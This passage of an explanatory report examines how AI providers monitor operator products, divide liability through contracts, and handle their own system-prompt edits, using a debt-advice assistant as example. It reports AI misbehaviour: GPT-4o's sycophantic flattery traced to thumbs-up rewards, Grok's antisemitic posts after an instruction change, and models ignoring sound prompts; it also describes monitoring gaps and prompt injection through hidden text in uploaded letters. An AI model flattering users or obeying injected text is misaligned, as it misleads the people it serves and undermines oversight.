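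OpenAI's current policy, in force since November 20, 2026, still requires its approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work. OpenAI must also approve services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not products like the debt-advice assistant, which only use a model to power their own features.

### Warnings, blocks and safety identifiers

OpenAI now checks products while people are using them. Its developer guide, *Safety checks*, describes the procedure for GPT-5 and later models. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, assign each request a level of risk. If an operator's requests are repeatedly rated high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organization's access to the model.

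An operator can reduce the risk of losing access by sending a safety identifier with each request. This is a fixed code for one end user, which the operator can make by scrambling an email address so that OpenAI doesn't receive the address. When OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its policies, it may delay the answer while it runs more checks. If it is confident that the user has broken them, it blocks that identifier without blocking other users. OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock an identifier, so it can't restore access to a user blocked by mistake. A block also accomplishes little if the operator lets the same person open a new account.

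In the last weeks of App Review, developers had to send identifiers for their users to OpenAI if they wanted to launch without waiting. OpenAI now recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. If an operator doesn't send them, OpenAI has a harder time telling one abusive user from a product that is abusive as a whole.

According to the guide, OpenAI may currently restrict individual users whose identifiers show risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, though it may change the criteria. A client who asks which bill to pay first would therefore not normally come to OpenAI's attention, whatever the assistant tells her.

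### Whether the monitoring covers the system prompt

The firm's software sends the system prompt with every request, so OpenAI's classifiers may well process it. But when OpenAI describes how it classifies requests, it doesn't mention assessing the system prompt separately or checking it when an operator changes it. The guide does list other safety checks on OpenAI's own models, all fine-tuned models and the tool that lets a model operate a computer. Customers who write a prompt therefore lack the assurance, given to those who fine-tune, that OpenAI will test the result.

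Blocking users also works badly if the operator's own system prompt is the problem. If the prompt contained instructions that made the model produce prohibited material, every client's request would carry them, and OpenAI might block one client after another without removing the cause. OpenAI would have to warn the firm or cut off its access, because only the firm could change the prompt.

Microsoft filters prompts and answers for harmful content as they pass through its service. A separate system checks for recurring signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review. AI models review the sample first, and Microsoft employees review it if necessary. The employees can see only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a possibly abusive pattern. Like OpenAI, Microsoft doesn't describe a check on the system prompt itself.

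Microsoft also has a tool that scores individual users for abuse if the operator identifies them in its requests. Microsoft says its ordinary abuse monitoring instead looks at the customer's resource, the account unit through which a product reaches the model. Monitoring the resource may be a better way to detect a faulty system prompt, because the resource belongs to the operator and its users share it.

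According to Microsoft, customers must submit a form for permission to modify the content filters or abuse monitoring, or to use certain restricted models. Other uses that comply with its terms don't require a form. The debt-advice firm would have to apply before relaxing a filter that blocks clients' messages about suicide, but it could tell the assistant to prioritize credit card debt over rent without applying.

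Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each trained to detect a particular kind of harm. When one detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malicious software, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer the reply. ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* quotes Anthropic's policy, which also allows it to modify or block answers and to suspend a customer. These measures can prevent harm, but the customer's log would not include the instructions Anthropic added.

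Anthropic leaves some of the checking to operators. It suggests that they turn on its free additional filters and set up their own human review of prompts that a model or moderation service marks as harmful. The firm could set up the same kind of review for answers that rank a credit card above rent.

### When the provider keeps no copy

Providers can classify a request as it arrives without storing it, but they can't review it later unless they keep a copy. In March 2023, OpenAI set a default limit of 30 days on keeping API customers' data, with stricter options for some. Microsoft customers can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which turns off human review and the storage that supports it. Microsoft may still run automated checks on their requests. If these suggest severe or repeated abuse, it may restrict the customer's access or ask them to turn human review back on.

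Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic to them for 30 days, even for customers whose earlier agreements said it would keep none. Anthropic cited evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. After business customers objected, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the monitoring data in cloud space that the customer controls.

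Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes customer-held storage and fully automated review as separate options that Anthropic offers for free. Anthropic is introducing the system in phases starting in fall 2026, and other commercial customers stay under its standard rules.

The firm has good reasons to keep copies of its clients' letters and debt records to a minimum. But a client who gets bad advice in March may not lose her home until August. By then a copy kept for 30 days would be gone, and under zero retention there would never have been one. An investigator would have to rely on the firm's log, or on monitoring data in the firm's cloud space if it still exists, so the party under investigation would hold the main evidence.

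### Assistants inside the provider's own store

Providers have more control over assistants that people publish inside the providers' own products. ChatGPT users can build and share customized versions called GPTs, which consist largely of written instructions, sometimes with uploaded files and connections to other services. Because builders enter the instructions on OpenAI's site, OpenAI has the text. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) allow it to store and test any part of a shared GPT, and to reject or remove one at any time. Users can also report a GPT that breaks the rules.

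OpenAI can therefore refuse a GPT because of its instructions before anyone else uses it. If the debt-advice firm published its assistant this way, an OpenAI reviewer could look for the offending line in the instructions. But the terms don't commit OpenAI to reading every GPT's instructions, and OpenAI judges GPTs against its own policies, so one that gives poor debt advice could still pass.

OpenAI has a more developed process for apps, which connect ChatGPT to another company's software. OpenAI says it may review or test an app at any time but is "not obligated to monitor" apps. In practice, developers submit their apps for review. *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, an update on the developer forum, explains that developers must now justify the labels on each of an app's tools, because missing explanations had led to avoidable rejections. OpenAI reviews an app again if its developer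 withdraws and resubmits it.

Later versions of an app can get a lighter check. Once OpenAI has approved an app to display content from other websites, new versions that use this feature skip the special review for it. This spares developers repeated delays, but the approval can still apply after the version the reviewer examined has been replaced.

### OpenAI stops storing operators' prompts

OpenAI also used to store the operator's prompt for some outside products. An operator could save a prompt on OpenAI's platform with blanks for details such as a customer's name. The operator's software then sent the prompt's identifier, optionally with a version number, instead of the full text. Everyone working on the same project could see the prompt. OpenAI once described such a prompt as a "versioned behavioral profile", which aptly describes what an auditor would want to find.

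OpenAI announced on June 3, 2026 that it would shut down this feature on November 30. It set the same date for closing its Evals platform, where operators could build and run tests of their prompts and models. Existing tests became read-only on October 31, according to OpenAI. An operator that used both services had to move its prompts and their tests elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Migrate from prompt objects* tells operators to put prompt text in their own code and track changes with Git, a program that records who changed a file, when and how. A colleague can then review each edit before it goes live, and software can test it automatically. OpenAI's *Prompting* advises operators to review prompt changes together with the product behavior they support, and to rerun their tests every time they publish.

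This may improve change control at many firms. With a stored prompt, an employee could alter a live assistant without releasing new software, which helped with urgent corrections but also made it easy to skip a review. If the firm follows OpenAI's advice, a colleague has to approve the line about commission-paying loans before the manager can add it. Git doesn't impose that rule by itself, however, and Yaron's survey suggests that many firms would have to introduce it, since 31 percent of respondents had no structured way of managing prompts.

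When a product is configured by a prompt, an auditor loses a record held outside the firm. People with enough access can rewrite the prompt's Git history, so the auditor may want a backup that the firm can't alter. The auditor also needs the firm's release records to establish which version was live on a given day, because the date the prompt changed in Git may differ from the date clients began to receive the new version.

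Stored prompts were optional, and storing a version did not mean anyone had approved it. Reviewing prompts therefore remains the operator's job after stored prompts are gone. But if a client and the operator disagree about what the prompt said in March, OpenAI will no longer have a version history that could settle the dispute.

### Why monitoring outcomes makes sense

OpenAI had reasons beyond convenience to stop approving products in advance. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published the same month as the "App Review" rules, OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3. Much of the misuse took forms it hadn't anticipated or hadn't expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had initially worried about long misleading articles and limited how much text products could generate,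 but a pilot study then showed that these limits had little effect on violations.

Approving the text of a prompt would have further problems, because the same text can affect two models differently, and both operators and outsiders change what the model receives after approval. Prior review can even prolong harm. If the firm found a bad conversation in its prompt and had to wait two business days for permission to remove it, it would have to shut down the assistant or keep giving the bad advice.

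Monitoring finds a fault only after somebody has received a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers a day, 1 percent of them wrongly tell clients to pay a credit card bill before overdue rent, and an employee checks 50 random answers a day and recognizes every mistake. By the formula used for repeated attacks, the chance of discovering the problem is about 39 percent on any one day and 92 percent within five days. Discovery takes two and a half days on average, by which time about 25 clients have received the wrong advice. Checking 200 answers a day would raise the daily chance to 87 percent. A second model could check all 1,000, but it would make its own mistakes.

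The calculation assumes someone is checking for this particular mistake. OpenAI's classifiers and Microsoft's filters don't check for it, so monitoring outcomes justifies dropping App Review only if operators monitor what providers don't. The debt-advice firm, for example, would need to sample its assistant's answers and follow up on what happens to clients.

Some faults are easier to find by reading the prompt than by checking the system's answers. An employee might check dozens of answers that recommend a loan without suspecting anything, because each can look reasonable by itself. A colleague who reads the manager's new instruction, and knows which lender pays the firm commission, can spot the conflict of interest at once. The firm should therefore have someone read every edit, which takes minutes, but still put most of its effort into testing and monitoring.

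### The two routes for the debt-advice firm

The firm could fine-tune a model through a provider that still accepts new customers, such as Microsoft, or put the same 500 conversations in a prompt. Both products would be monitored in use, so fine-tuning adds checks without removing any. The table lists OpenAI and Microsoft by name where they differ.

| | Fine-tuned model | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
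| Provider's review before launch | Screens the training file, then tests the finished model | None |
| Threshold for launch | Limits for each category of harm, which neither company publishes in full | None |
| Firm's review before launch | Whatever the firm chooses to do | Whatever the firm chooses to do |
| Provider's monitoring in use | Filters or classifiers on requests | The same |
| Threshold for action in use | Repeated high-risk requests at OpenAI; signs of recurring abuse at Microsoft | The same |
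| Record at the provider | Model identifier and test result, which at Microsoft is only "deployable" or not | Requests for a limited time, or nothing |
| Record at the firm | The training file and any system prompt, if the firm kept them | Prompt history, release records and request logs, if the firm kept them |
| After a change to the 500 conversations | New training job, new screening and new test | The next request uses the new text, with no new check |
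| After a change to the system prompt's rules | No retest that either company describes | No check that either company describes |
| Check that rent comes before credit cards | Only the firm's own | Only the firm's own |

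## How provider rules and contracts divide responsibility

When the debt-advice firm opened its account, it accepted the provider's terms, probably with one click. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms make the firm responsible for its prompt and for judging whether the model's answers are fit to give to clients. If a client sues the provider over bad advice, the firm may have to cover the provider's losses as well as its own. Both companies also publish rules for how their models should treat operators and users. These rules protect clients against some instructions in a prompt, but they don't change who must cover the losses.

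### Everything the firm sends is its input

OpenAI's *Business Terms* made customers responsible for "all Input". A new contract took effect on May 31, 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a thread on the company's developer forum. The new contract contains the same clause, along with one that makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". The current version dates from January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Both clauses are also in OpenAI's edition for US government customers, which the government's purchasing agency approved on April 30, 2026.

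The May 2025 agreement doesn't mention system prompts. It defines input as whatever the customer and its users put into the service, which covers the firm's rules, its 500 conversations, the client's question and the letter she uploads. A single request may contain text by nine authors, but only the firm and OpenAI are parties to the contract, and the firm is responsible for nearly everything that OpenAI didn't write. That includes any instruction a stranger hid in the letter, because the firm sent it.

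Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* define inputs in much the same way. Before using or sharing outputs, the customer must decide whether they suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. It must also warn its users not to rely on factual statements in the outputs without checking them independently. This warning is awkward for an advice service, because clients who need the assistant to tell them which debts come first are unlikely to be able to check the answer themselves.

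xAI's enterprise terms of April 2025 rule out any direct contract between xAI and the people who use its customers' products. The customer remains responsible to xAI for those users.

OpenAI applies the same principle to people who write instructions inside its own products. Under its service terms, updated in November 2026, someone who builds a GPT is "solely responsible" for its instructions and for any output based on them. People who use OpenAI's agents are responsible for what the agents do on their behalf and for supervising them as closely as the task requires.

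### Who pays when a client sues

The May 2025 agreement includes an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a legal claim. The firm must defend OpenAI and pay the damages if a third party's claim relates to the firm's application, its inputs or its outputs. The older Business Terms listed the application and the input but not the output. Adding outputs may make little practical difference, since a claim over the assistant's advice would relate to the application anyway, but it removes an argument that the prompt was sound and only the model's answer was wrong.

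Anthropic asks less of its customers, who must cover claims related to their inputs, or to use that breaks the usage policy and certain other restrictions. The list doesn't include outputs, so a firm whose prompt contained the correct rent rule could argue that the claim came from the model's failure to follow it. Anthropic could reply that every answer is related to the input that produced it. The firm may get more help from another clause, under which it owes nothing to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, willful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no such exception to the customer's promise.

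In return, both providers cover customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, such as copyright. This promise doesn't help the firm when a client loses her home, because her claim isn't about intellectual property.

In November 2023, Microsoft extended its promise to protect customers against copyright claims to users of its service for OpenAI's models, on condition that their system prompts told the model to avoid infringement. Customers also had to test for copied material and keep a report of the results. The OpenAI and Anthropic contracts have no comparable condition for harmful advice, but Microsoft's example shows that a provider can offer to share a loss if customers can show that they wrote a careful prompt.

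Both companies' contracts also cap their liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although OpenAI lifts the cap for gross negligence and willful misconduct. If the firm paid OpenAI $3,000 a year, it could normally recover no more than $3,000. The firm's promise to indemnify OpenAI has no cap, so if a court ordered OpenAI to pay a client $60,000, the firm would owe the full amount.

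The cap is even lower for apps that run inside ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), OpenAI's total liability is at most $100, and the developer indemnifies OpenAI for claims about the app.

In the government edition of its terms, OpenAI removed the customer's indemnity and lifted the liability cap for injuries or deaths caused by its own negligence. It had little choice about the indemnity, because US agencies generally can't make open-ended promises to pay, but it still sells to them without that protection. A small firm that clicks "I agree" doesn't have the leverage to get the same terms.

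These clauses only divide liability between the provider and the operator. The client signed neither contract, so the clauses can't determine whether the law lets her sue the provider. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also gives outsiders no rights, so she can't use it to make OpenAI enforce its usage policy. If the firm and OpenAI disagree about whose fault the bad advice was, they must normally go to arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so other operators may learn little from the outcome.

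### What the usage policies demand of an advice service

The contracts require customers to follow the provider's usage policy. The policy OpenAI put into effect in November 2026 regulates what people use the models for and doesn't mention system prompts, so an instruction in a prompt breaks the policy only if it serves a forbidden use.

One such use is offering an AI tool that gives people tailored advice requiring a license "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Whether debt advice requires a license depends on where the firm works. If it does, the firm has to guess what involvement is appropriate, because OpenAI doesn't define it. Having a licensed adviser write the 500 conversations might be enough, or OpenAI might expect an adviser to check individual answers.

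A separate rule bans automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas including housing, credit and legal matters. An assistant that only tells a client which bill to pay may fall outside this rule, because the client pays it herself. If the assistant sends a repayment offer to her card company, a person should review the offer first.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is stricter and more precise. Under the version in force since November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a qualified person must review certain kinds of advice before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the power to change the advice and remains responsible for its accuracy. The recipient must also be told that AI helped produce it. In 2025, Anthropic's high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing uses, but they now apply to anyone who uses its models for such advice.

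The debt-advice firm is a borderline case. The finance entry covers recommendations of specific investment products and help with taxes, and the credit entry covers lending decisions. Neither mentions the order in which someone should pay debts. But the legal entry covers advice on a person's rights or on what to do in a specific legal matter, so a qualified person has to approve the assistant's advice on how to respond to an eviction notice before the client receives it.

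Meeting the review requirement would change the product. Suppose 200 of the assistant's 1,000 daily answers concern a client's legal position and each takes five minutes to review. Review would take almost 17 hours a day, so the firm would need two full-time advisers, and clients could no longer expect an immediate reply. The firm might do better to have the assistant pass all eviction questions to staff. Neither provider inspects ordinary products before launch, so an operator that ignores the requirement may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

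The firm doesn't need OpenAI's prior approval for an assistant that only uses a model. But if it let local charities send their own prompts to the model through its account, it would probably count as a platform that gives others direct access and would have to apply for approval.

Some of the rules also limit how an operator can test its assistant. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around its safeguards, though it permits model evaluation in general. Anthropic requires prior authorization to deliberately bypass its models' restrictions through jailbreaking or prompt injection. The firm has good reason to test whether a doctored letter can mislead its assistant, but it should get written permission before any aggressive testing, because the provider's monitoring may otherwise flag the test as an attack.

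OpenAI's policy also forbids the firm from using the assistant's answers to train a model meant to replace OpenAI's. If the firm trains a replacement elsewhere, it must use other material, such as its human advisers' conversations. The May 2025 agreement does let customers train classifiers on output if they keep the classifiers in-house, so the firm could use past answers to train a monitor that flags violations of the rent rule.

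The table compares the two companies' rules as they apply to the firm. The OpenAI contract terms are those of May 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does the contract name system prompts? | No, but "Input" covers them | No, but "Inputs" covers them |
| Who is responsible for them? | The customer | The customer |
| Human involvement in advice | A licensed professional, if the advice requires a license | A qualified reviewer for legal advice and other listed kinds, before delivery |
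| Examples of forbidden aims | Fraud, exploiting vulnerable people, claiming that the AI has professional credentials | Predatory lending, abusive debt collection, manipulation, posing as a human |
| What users must be told | No general duty to disclose AI in the usage policy | That AI helped produce high-risk advice, and that factual statements need checking |
| What the provider indemnifies | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
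| What the customer indemnifies | Claims about its application, inputs, outputs or breach of contract | Claims about its inputs or about breach of the usage policy and certain restrictions |
| Penalty for a breach | Limited, suspended or terminated access | A warning, or slowed, limited, suspended or terminated access |

Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 has a rule similar to OpenAI's on high-stakes decisions. It bans automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as finance and housing, unless a person supervises them. ConductAtlas quotes an xAI clause that sets out the company's "sole liability" for infringement claims. This is again a promise about intellectual property, so it wouldn't help a firm whose assistant gave bad advice.

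### The rulebooks that models learn

A usage policy binds the operator. Providers use a separate document in training to teach the model how to treat the operator's instructions. OpenAI calls this document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

OpenAI's ranking of instructions, which Guo and colleagues trained a model to follow, comes from the Model Spec's chain of command. The versions from late 2025 have five levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them, even through a system message. System rules come second, which OpenAI can change through a system message but operators can't. The operator's instructions come third and the user's fourth. Guidelines come last. They are defaults on matters such as style, and an operator or user can change them even implicitly. Text in an uploaded letter or a tool's result has no authority of its own, so the model should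 treat it as information.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares the operator to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even if the operator doesn't give one. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users or give users more freedom, up to the operator's own level of trust, but they can't have Claude work against its users.

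The next table applies these rules to instructions that a debt-advice firm might write.

| Instruction in the system prompt | What Anthropic expects Claude to do |
|---|---|
| Use the name Penny and write in plain English | Follow it |
| Discuss only debt | Follow it, but tell clients what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere |
| Keep these instructions confidential | Follow it, but don't deny that they exist |
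| Claim to be a human adviser | Refuse to do so when a client sincerely asks |
| Say that an offer ends tonight when it doesn't | Refuse |
| Never mention emergency services | Mention them anyway if someone's life is at risk |
| Help collect clients' data illegally | Refuse |

These protections work only if the model recognizes the danger. Suppose the manager who wants commission writes, "If a client has several debts, recommend a consolidation loan from this lender." The instruction doesn't mention the commission, and a firm could have an honest reason to prefer one lender, so Claude would probably give the firm the benefit of the doubt. Claude would be much more likely to refuse an instruction to hide the commission. The protections are therefore strongest against operators who state their bad intentions, which a careful cheat would not do.

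The rulebooks also describe intended behavior, which a model may not always follow, and it isn't clear that an operator could hold a provider to its rulebook. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises that its services will match its documentation "in all material respects", including documentation it makes public. An operator could argue that the Model Spec is part of this documentation, and that OpenAI broke its promise if a model ignored a clear operator instruction. OpenAI could answer that the Model Spec sets goals for its models rather than describing a service. Even if the operator won, the cap on damages would still apply.

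### Should the operator carry the loss?

There are good reasons to make operators responsible for their prompts. The debt-advice firm knows its clients, and knows they can lose their homes if they don't pay rent. It chose the model, wrote the examples and can shut the assistant down quickly. OpenAI can't learn the right order of payments for every advice service, or the equivalent rule for every other product that uses its models. If providers had to pay for every operator's mistakes, they would probably raise prices, bring back slow reviews or ban debt advice altogether. People who can't afford an adviser would then lose a cheap source of help.

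These reasons justify holding the firm responsible for its prompt, but the contracts also leave it with most of the risk that the model will ignore a good prompt. Even GPT-5.4 sometimes ignored good prompts in McCauley and colleagues' tests, and the firm cannot correct the model's weights or read the text that the provider places above the firm's prompt.

The terms give a customer few ways to find out more about the model. A customer can ask OpenAI for an audit report once a year, but the report covers security, so it wouldn't show how often the model disobeys. Anthropic can ask a customer how it uses the service, but the customer has no matching right to ask about the model. OpenAI must give notice of an update only if the update materially reduces what the service can do, so it might not have to announce one that made the model slightly worse at following payment rules.

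Providers are also better placed to notice a fault that many products share. If a model starts to ignore payment rules at 50 firms, each firm may see one strange answer and attribute it to chance. The provider handles requests from all 50 and could detect the pattern if it keeps enough data. Under the present terms, the provider has little contractual reason to look for such patterns, since its customers have agreed to bear the cost.

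The operator should answer for the words it wrote, the outside text it chose to let in, and the tests it could have run but skipped. Making the operator also insure the provider against the model's own failures is harder to justify. A fairer contract could borrow from Microsoft's copyright promise. The provider would publish how often its model obeys a clear instruction, and it would share the loss if an operator could show that it had given such an instruction, tested it and kept the log. Providers would object, correctly, that a test result depends on the whole prompt, which they don't control. But investigators can test the instruction alone and then with the full prompt, which they would have to do anyway to find the cause.

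### How the terms apply to the debt-advice firm

Suppose the firm uses OpenAI under the May 2025 terms, and a client loses her home after the assistant tells her to pay her card before her rent. The cause may be a bad sample conversation, a hidden line in the card company's letter or a model that ignored a sound prompt. The contract between OpenAI and the firm has nearly the same effect in each case, because the firm must indemnify OpenAI if the client sues.

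Under Anthropic's terms, the cause would matter more. If the prompt was sound, the firm could dispute whether the claim relates to its inputs. Its position would be weaker if the conversation involved a legal matter, such as an eviction notice, and no qualified person had reviewed the answer. The firm would then have broken the usage policy, and the firm's indemnity clearly covers claims related to that breach, so the missing review could cost it more than a badly written rule.

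The firm is most clearly at fault in the case of the commission-paying loan. If the manager's instruction led the assistant to push unsuitable loans on people in financial trouble, it could break OpenAI's ban on exploiting vulnerable people and Anthropic's ban on predatory lending. Either provider could then cut off the firm's access. That would protect future clients, at least until the firm moved its prompt to another provider, but it wouldn't compensate anyone who had already taken out a loan.

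## When a provider changes its own system prompt

Some providers place their own text above customers' prompts. Providers also write the system prompts for their own products, such as ChatGPT, and one edit to such a prompt can change what millions of people read the same day.

The best-documented mistakes happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot Grok replies publicly to people on Musk's social network, X, so people soon notice its strange answers.

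### Grok in February, May and July 2025

In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt, which xAI had left open to them, to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin didn't name the employee, but said the person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line once users complained. Nolan calls the censorship brief, but Babuschkin didn't say when the line was added or removed. He offered no new check in the posts Nolan quotes, and said the system was "working as it should".

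He was partly right, since users could read the prompt and caught the line. But a single employee had been able to change how a public chatbot handled criticism of the company's owner.

The next edit did have to get past a review. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about HBO's name changes or a baseball player's salary. X users posted the answers, and CNBC reproduced them. By the next day, Grok seemed normal again.

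xAI said that the edit had circumvented its review process, but it named nobody. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, an article on the aftermath, adds that xAI later blamed the same edit for an answer in which Grok doubted how many Jews the Nazis had killed. xAI didn't disclose how it had been worded, so outsiders can't judge whether an instruction about South Africa could have had that effect.

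The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* reproduces much of xAI's statement on the July incident. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI changed code that runs before the Grok bot answers. The change restored old instructions about how to interpret X users' posts, and Grok began to publish antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. The update stayed active for 16 hours. xAI thanked users for identifying the problem and again named nobody. It said it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system, and promised to run tests and publish the new prompt.

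This incident exposed a gap in the promise xAI had made in May. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, looked for one of the instructions that xAI blamed, which told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". He reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that it had never appeared in xAI's published prompts. The published prompts did contain a similar line, which Willison at first suspected. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. People who relied on the published prompts could therefore plausibly blame that line, but by xAI's account it was not the cause.

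### OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update

OpenAI also had to reverse a change in April 2025, though that change was to the model's weights rather than its system prompt. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, in that it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

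OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to training. The company had made several changes, including rewarding answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It believes these changes together weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend from user feedback and its own monitoring. Late on Sunday, April 27, it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI called the launch its own wrong decision and didn't name or blame any individual. It promised to let personality problems block a launch, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes.

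### Two cases from 2026

A habit that comes from a model's weights can seem to come from its prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models increasingly put goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per answer as the rest of ChatGPT did.

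The Nerdy prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI had trained its models to suit that personality, and the reward it used happened to favor creature words. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt as in those written with it. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality but still had the habit. OpenAI therefore added an instruction not to mention goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding product, and published a command for removing it. Anyone who uses the same weights without the instruction will still see the habit. If the fault were more serious, this would matter to the debt-advice firm, which rents the model but doesn't get the prompts of OpenAI's own products.

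A prompt edit at Anthropic did harm although nobody had broken a rule. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company tried to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy in its coding product. Anthropic added a line to the prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. It tested the line for several weeks, saw no decline in the results and released it with the model on April 16, 2026. Later, while investigating users' complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

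The complaints had started in early March, before that line existed. Anthropic had lowered the default for how much the model reasons, and later a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn in some conversations. These two changes and the prompt line affected different users at different times, so Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing their effects from normal variation in feedback.

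Outside interference can further complicate an investigation. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) covers an August incident that Grok attributed to prompt injection, but a chatbot's account of its own failure is poor evidence.

### What lay in the prompt and what in the weights

xAI described the July 2025 failure as independent of its language model. Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a change to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into such behavior. The objection fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the same bad examples can corrupt one model and leave another unaffected. The old instructions may have set off the posts while the weights determined how far Grok went.

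| Incident | Where the fault lay | Time in use | What ended or reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Prompt | "Briefly" | xAI removed the line |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | About five days | A prompt edit, then the earlier weights |
| Grok, May 2025 | Prompt | About a day or less | xAI gave few details |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that inserted old instructions, perhaps also the weights | 16 hours | xAI removed the old code |
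| GPT-5.5 in Codex, 2026 | Weights | Still in the weights | A prompt instruction hides it |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Prompt | Four days | Anthropic removed the line |

A provider can separate the causes if it has kept both versions of the weights and both versions of the prompt. Let r(w, p) be the share of bad answers with weights w and prompt p, where 0 stands for the old version and 1 for the new. Then

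Effect of the prompt = r(w₀, p₁) − r(w₀, p₀)

Effect of the weights = r(w₁, p₀) − r(w₀, p₀)

Effect of the combination = r(w₁, p₁) − r(w₁, p₀) − r(w₀, p₁) + r(w₀, p₀)

Suppose a system gives bad answers 1 percent of the time with its old prompt and old weights, 3 percent with only the prompt changed, 4 percent with only the weights changed, and 20 percent with both changed. The prompt adds two points and the weights add three, so a team that had tested each change separately would have expected about 6 percent. The other 14 points appear only when the new prompt and new weights are combined. Anthropic did part of this comparison when it ran its test on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The score fell for both, which suggested that the cause was the prompt and not the new model.

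### An edit gets less review than a model

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode lists the checks a new ChatGPT model went through in 2025. The company tested the model on stored sets of questions about mathematics, coding and personality, and specialists talked to it at length. Safety tests could block the release. For the most capable models, testers also tried to provoke dangerous behavior. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users to compare their reactions with everyone else's.

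The sycophantic update passed all these checks. Some specialists thought it felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy and the trial users liked the model, so OpenAI released it.

Providers have tested some prompt edits for several weeks and others not at all. Anthropic spent weeks testing its word limit, xAI released its February edit without a second person reviewing it, and OpenAI released its emergency edit on the same day it concluded that something was wrong. OpenAI's haste was reasonable, since every hour of delay left people with the worse model, but it would be a bad example to follow for routine edits.

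New models don't always get a published review either. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. xAI published the card in August.

When a provider does publish a model card, readers need to know which prompt the testers used. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives separate results for the version sold to developers and the one on the website, and includes tests with the refusal policy in the system prompt. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) discloses that xAI put a fixed reminder of its safety policy before developers' own prompts. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that xAI trained the model on its refusal policy, then tested it with single requests that broke the policy.

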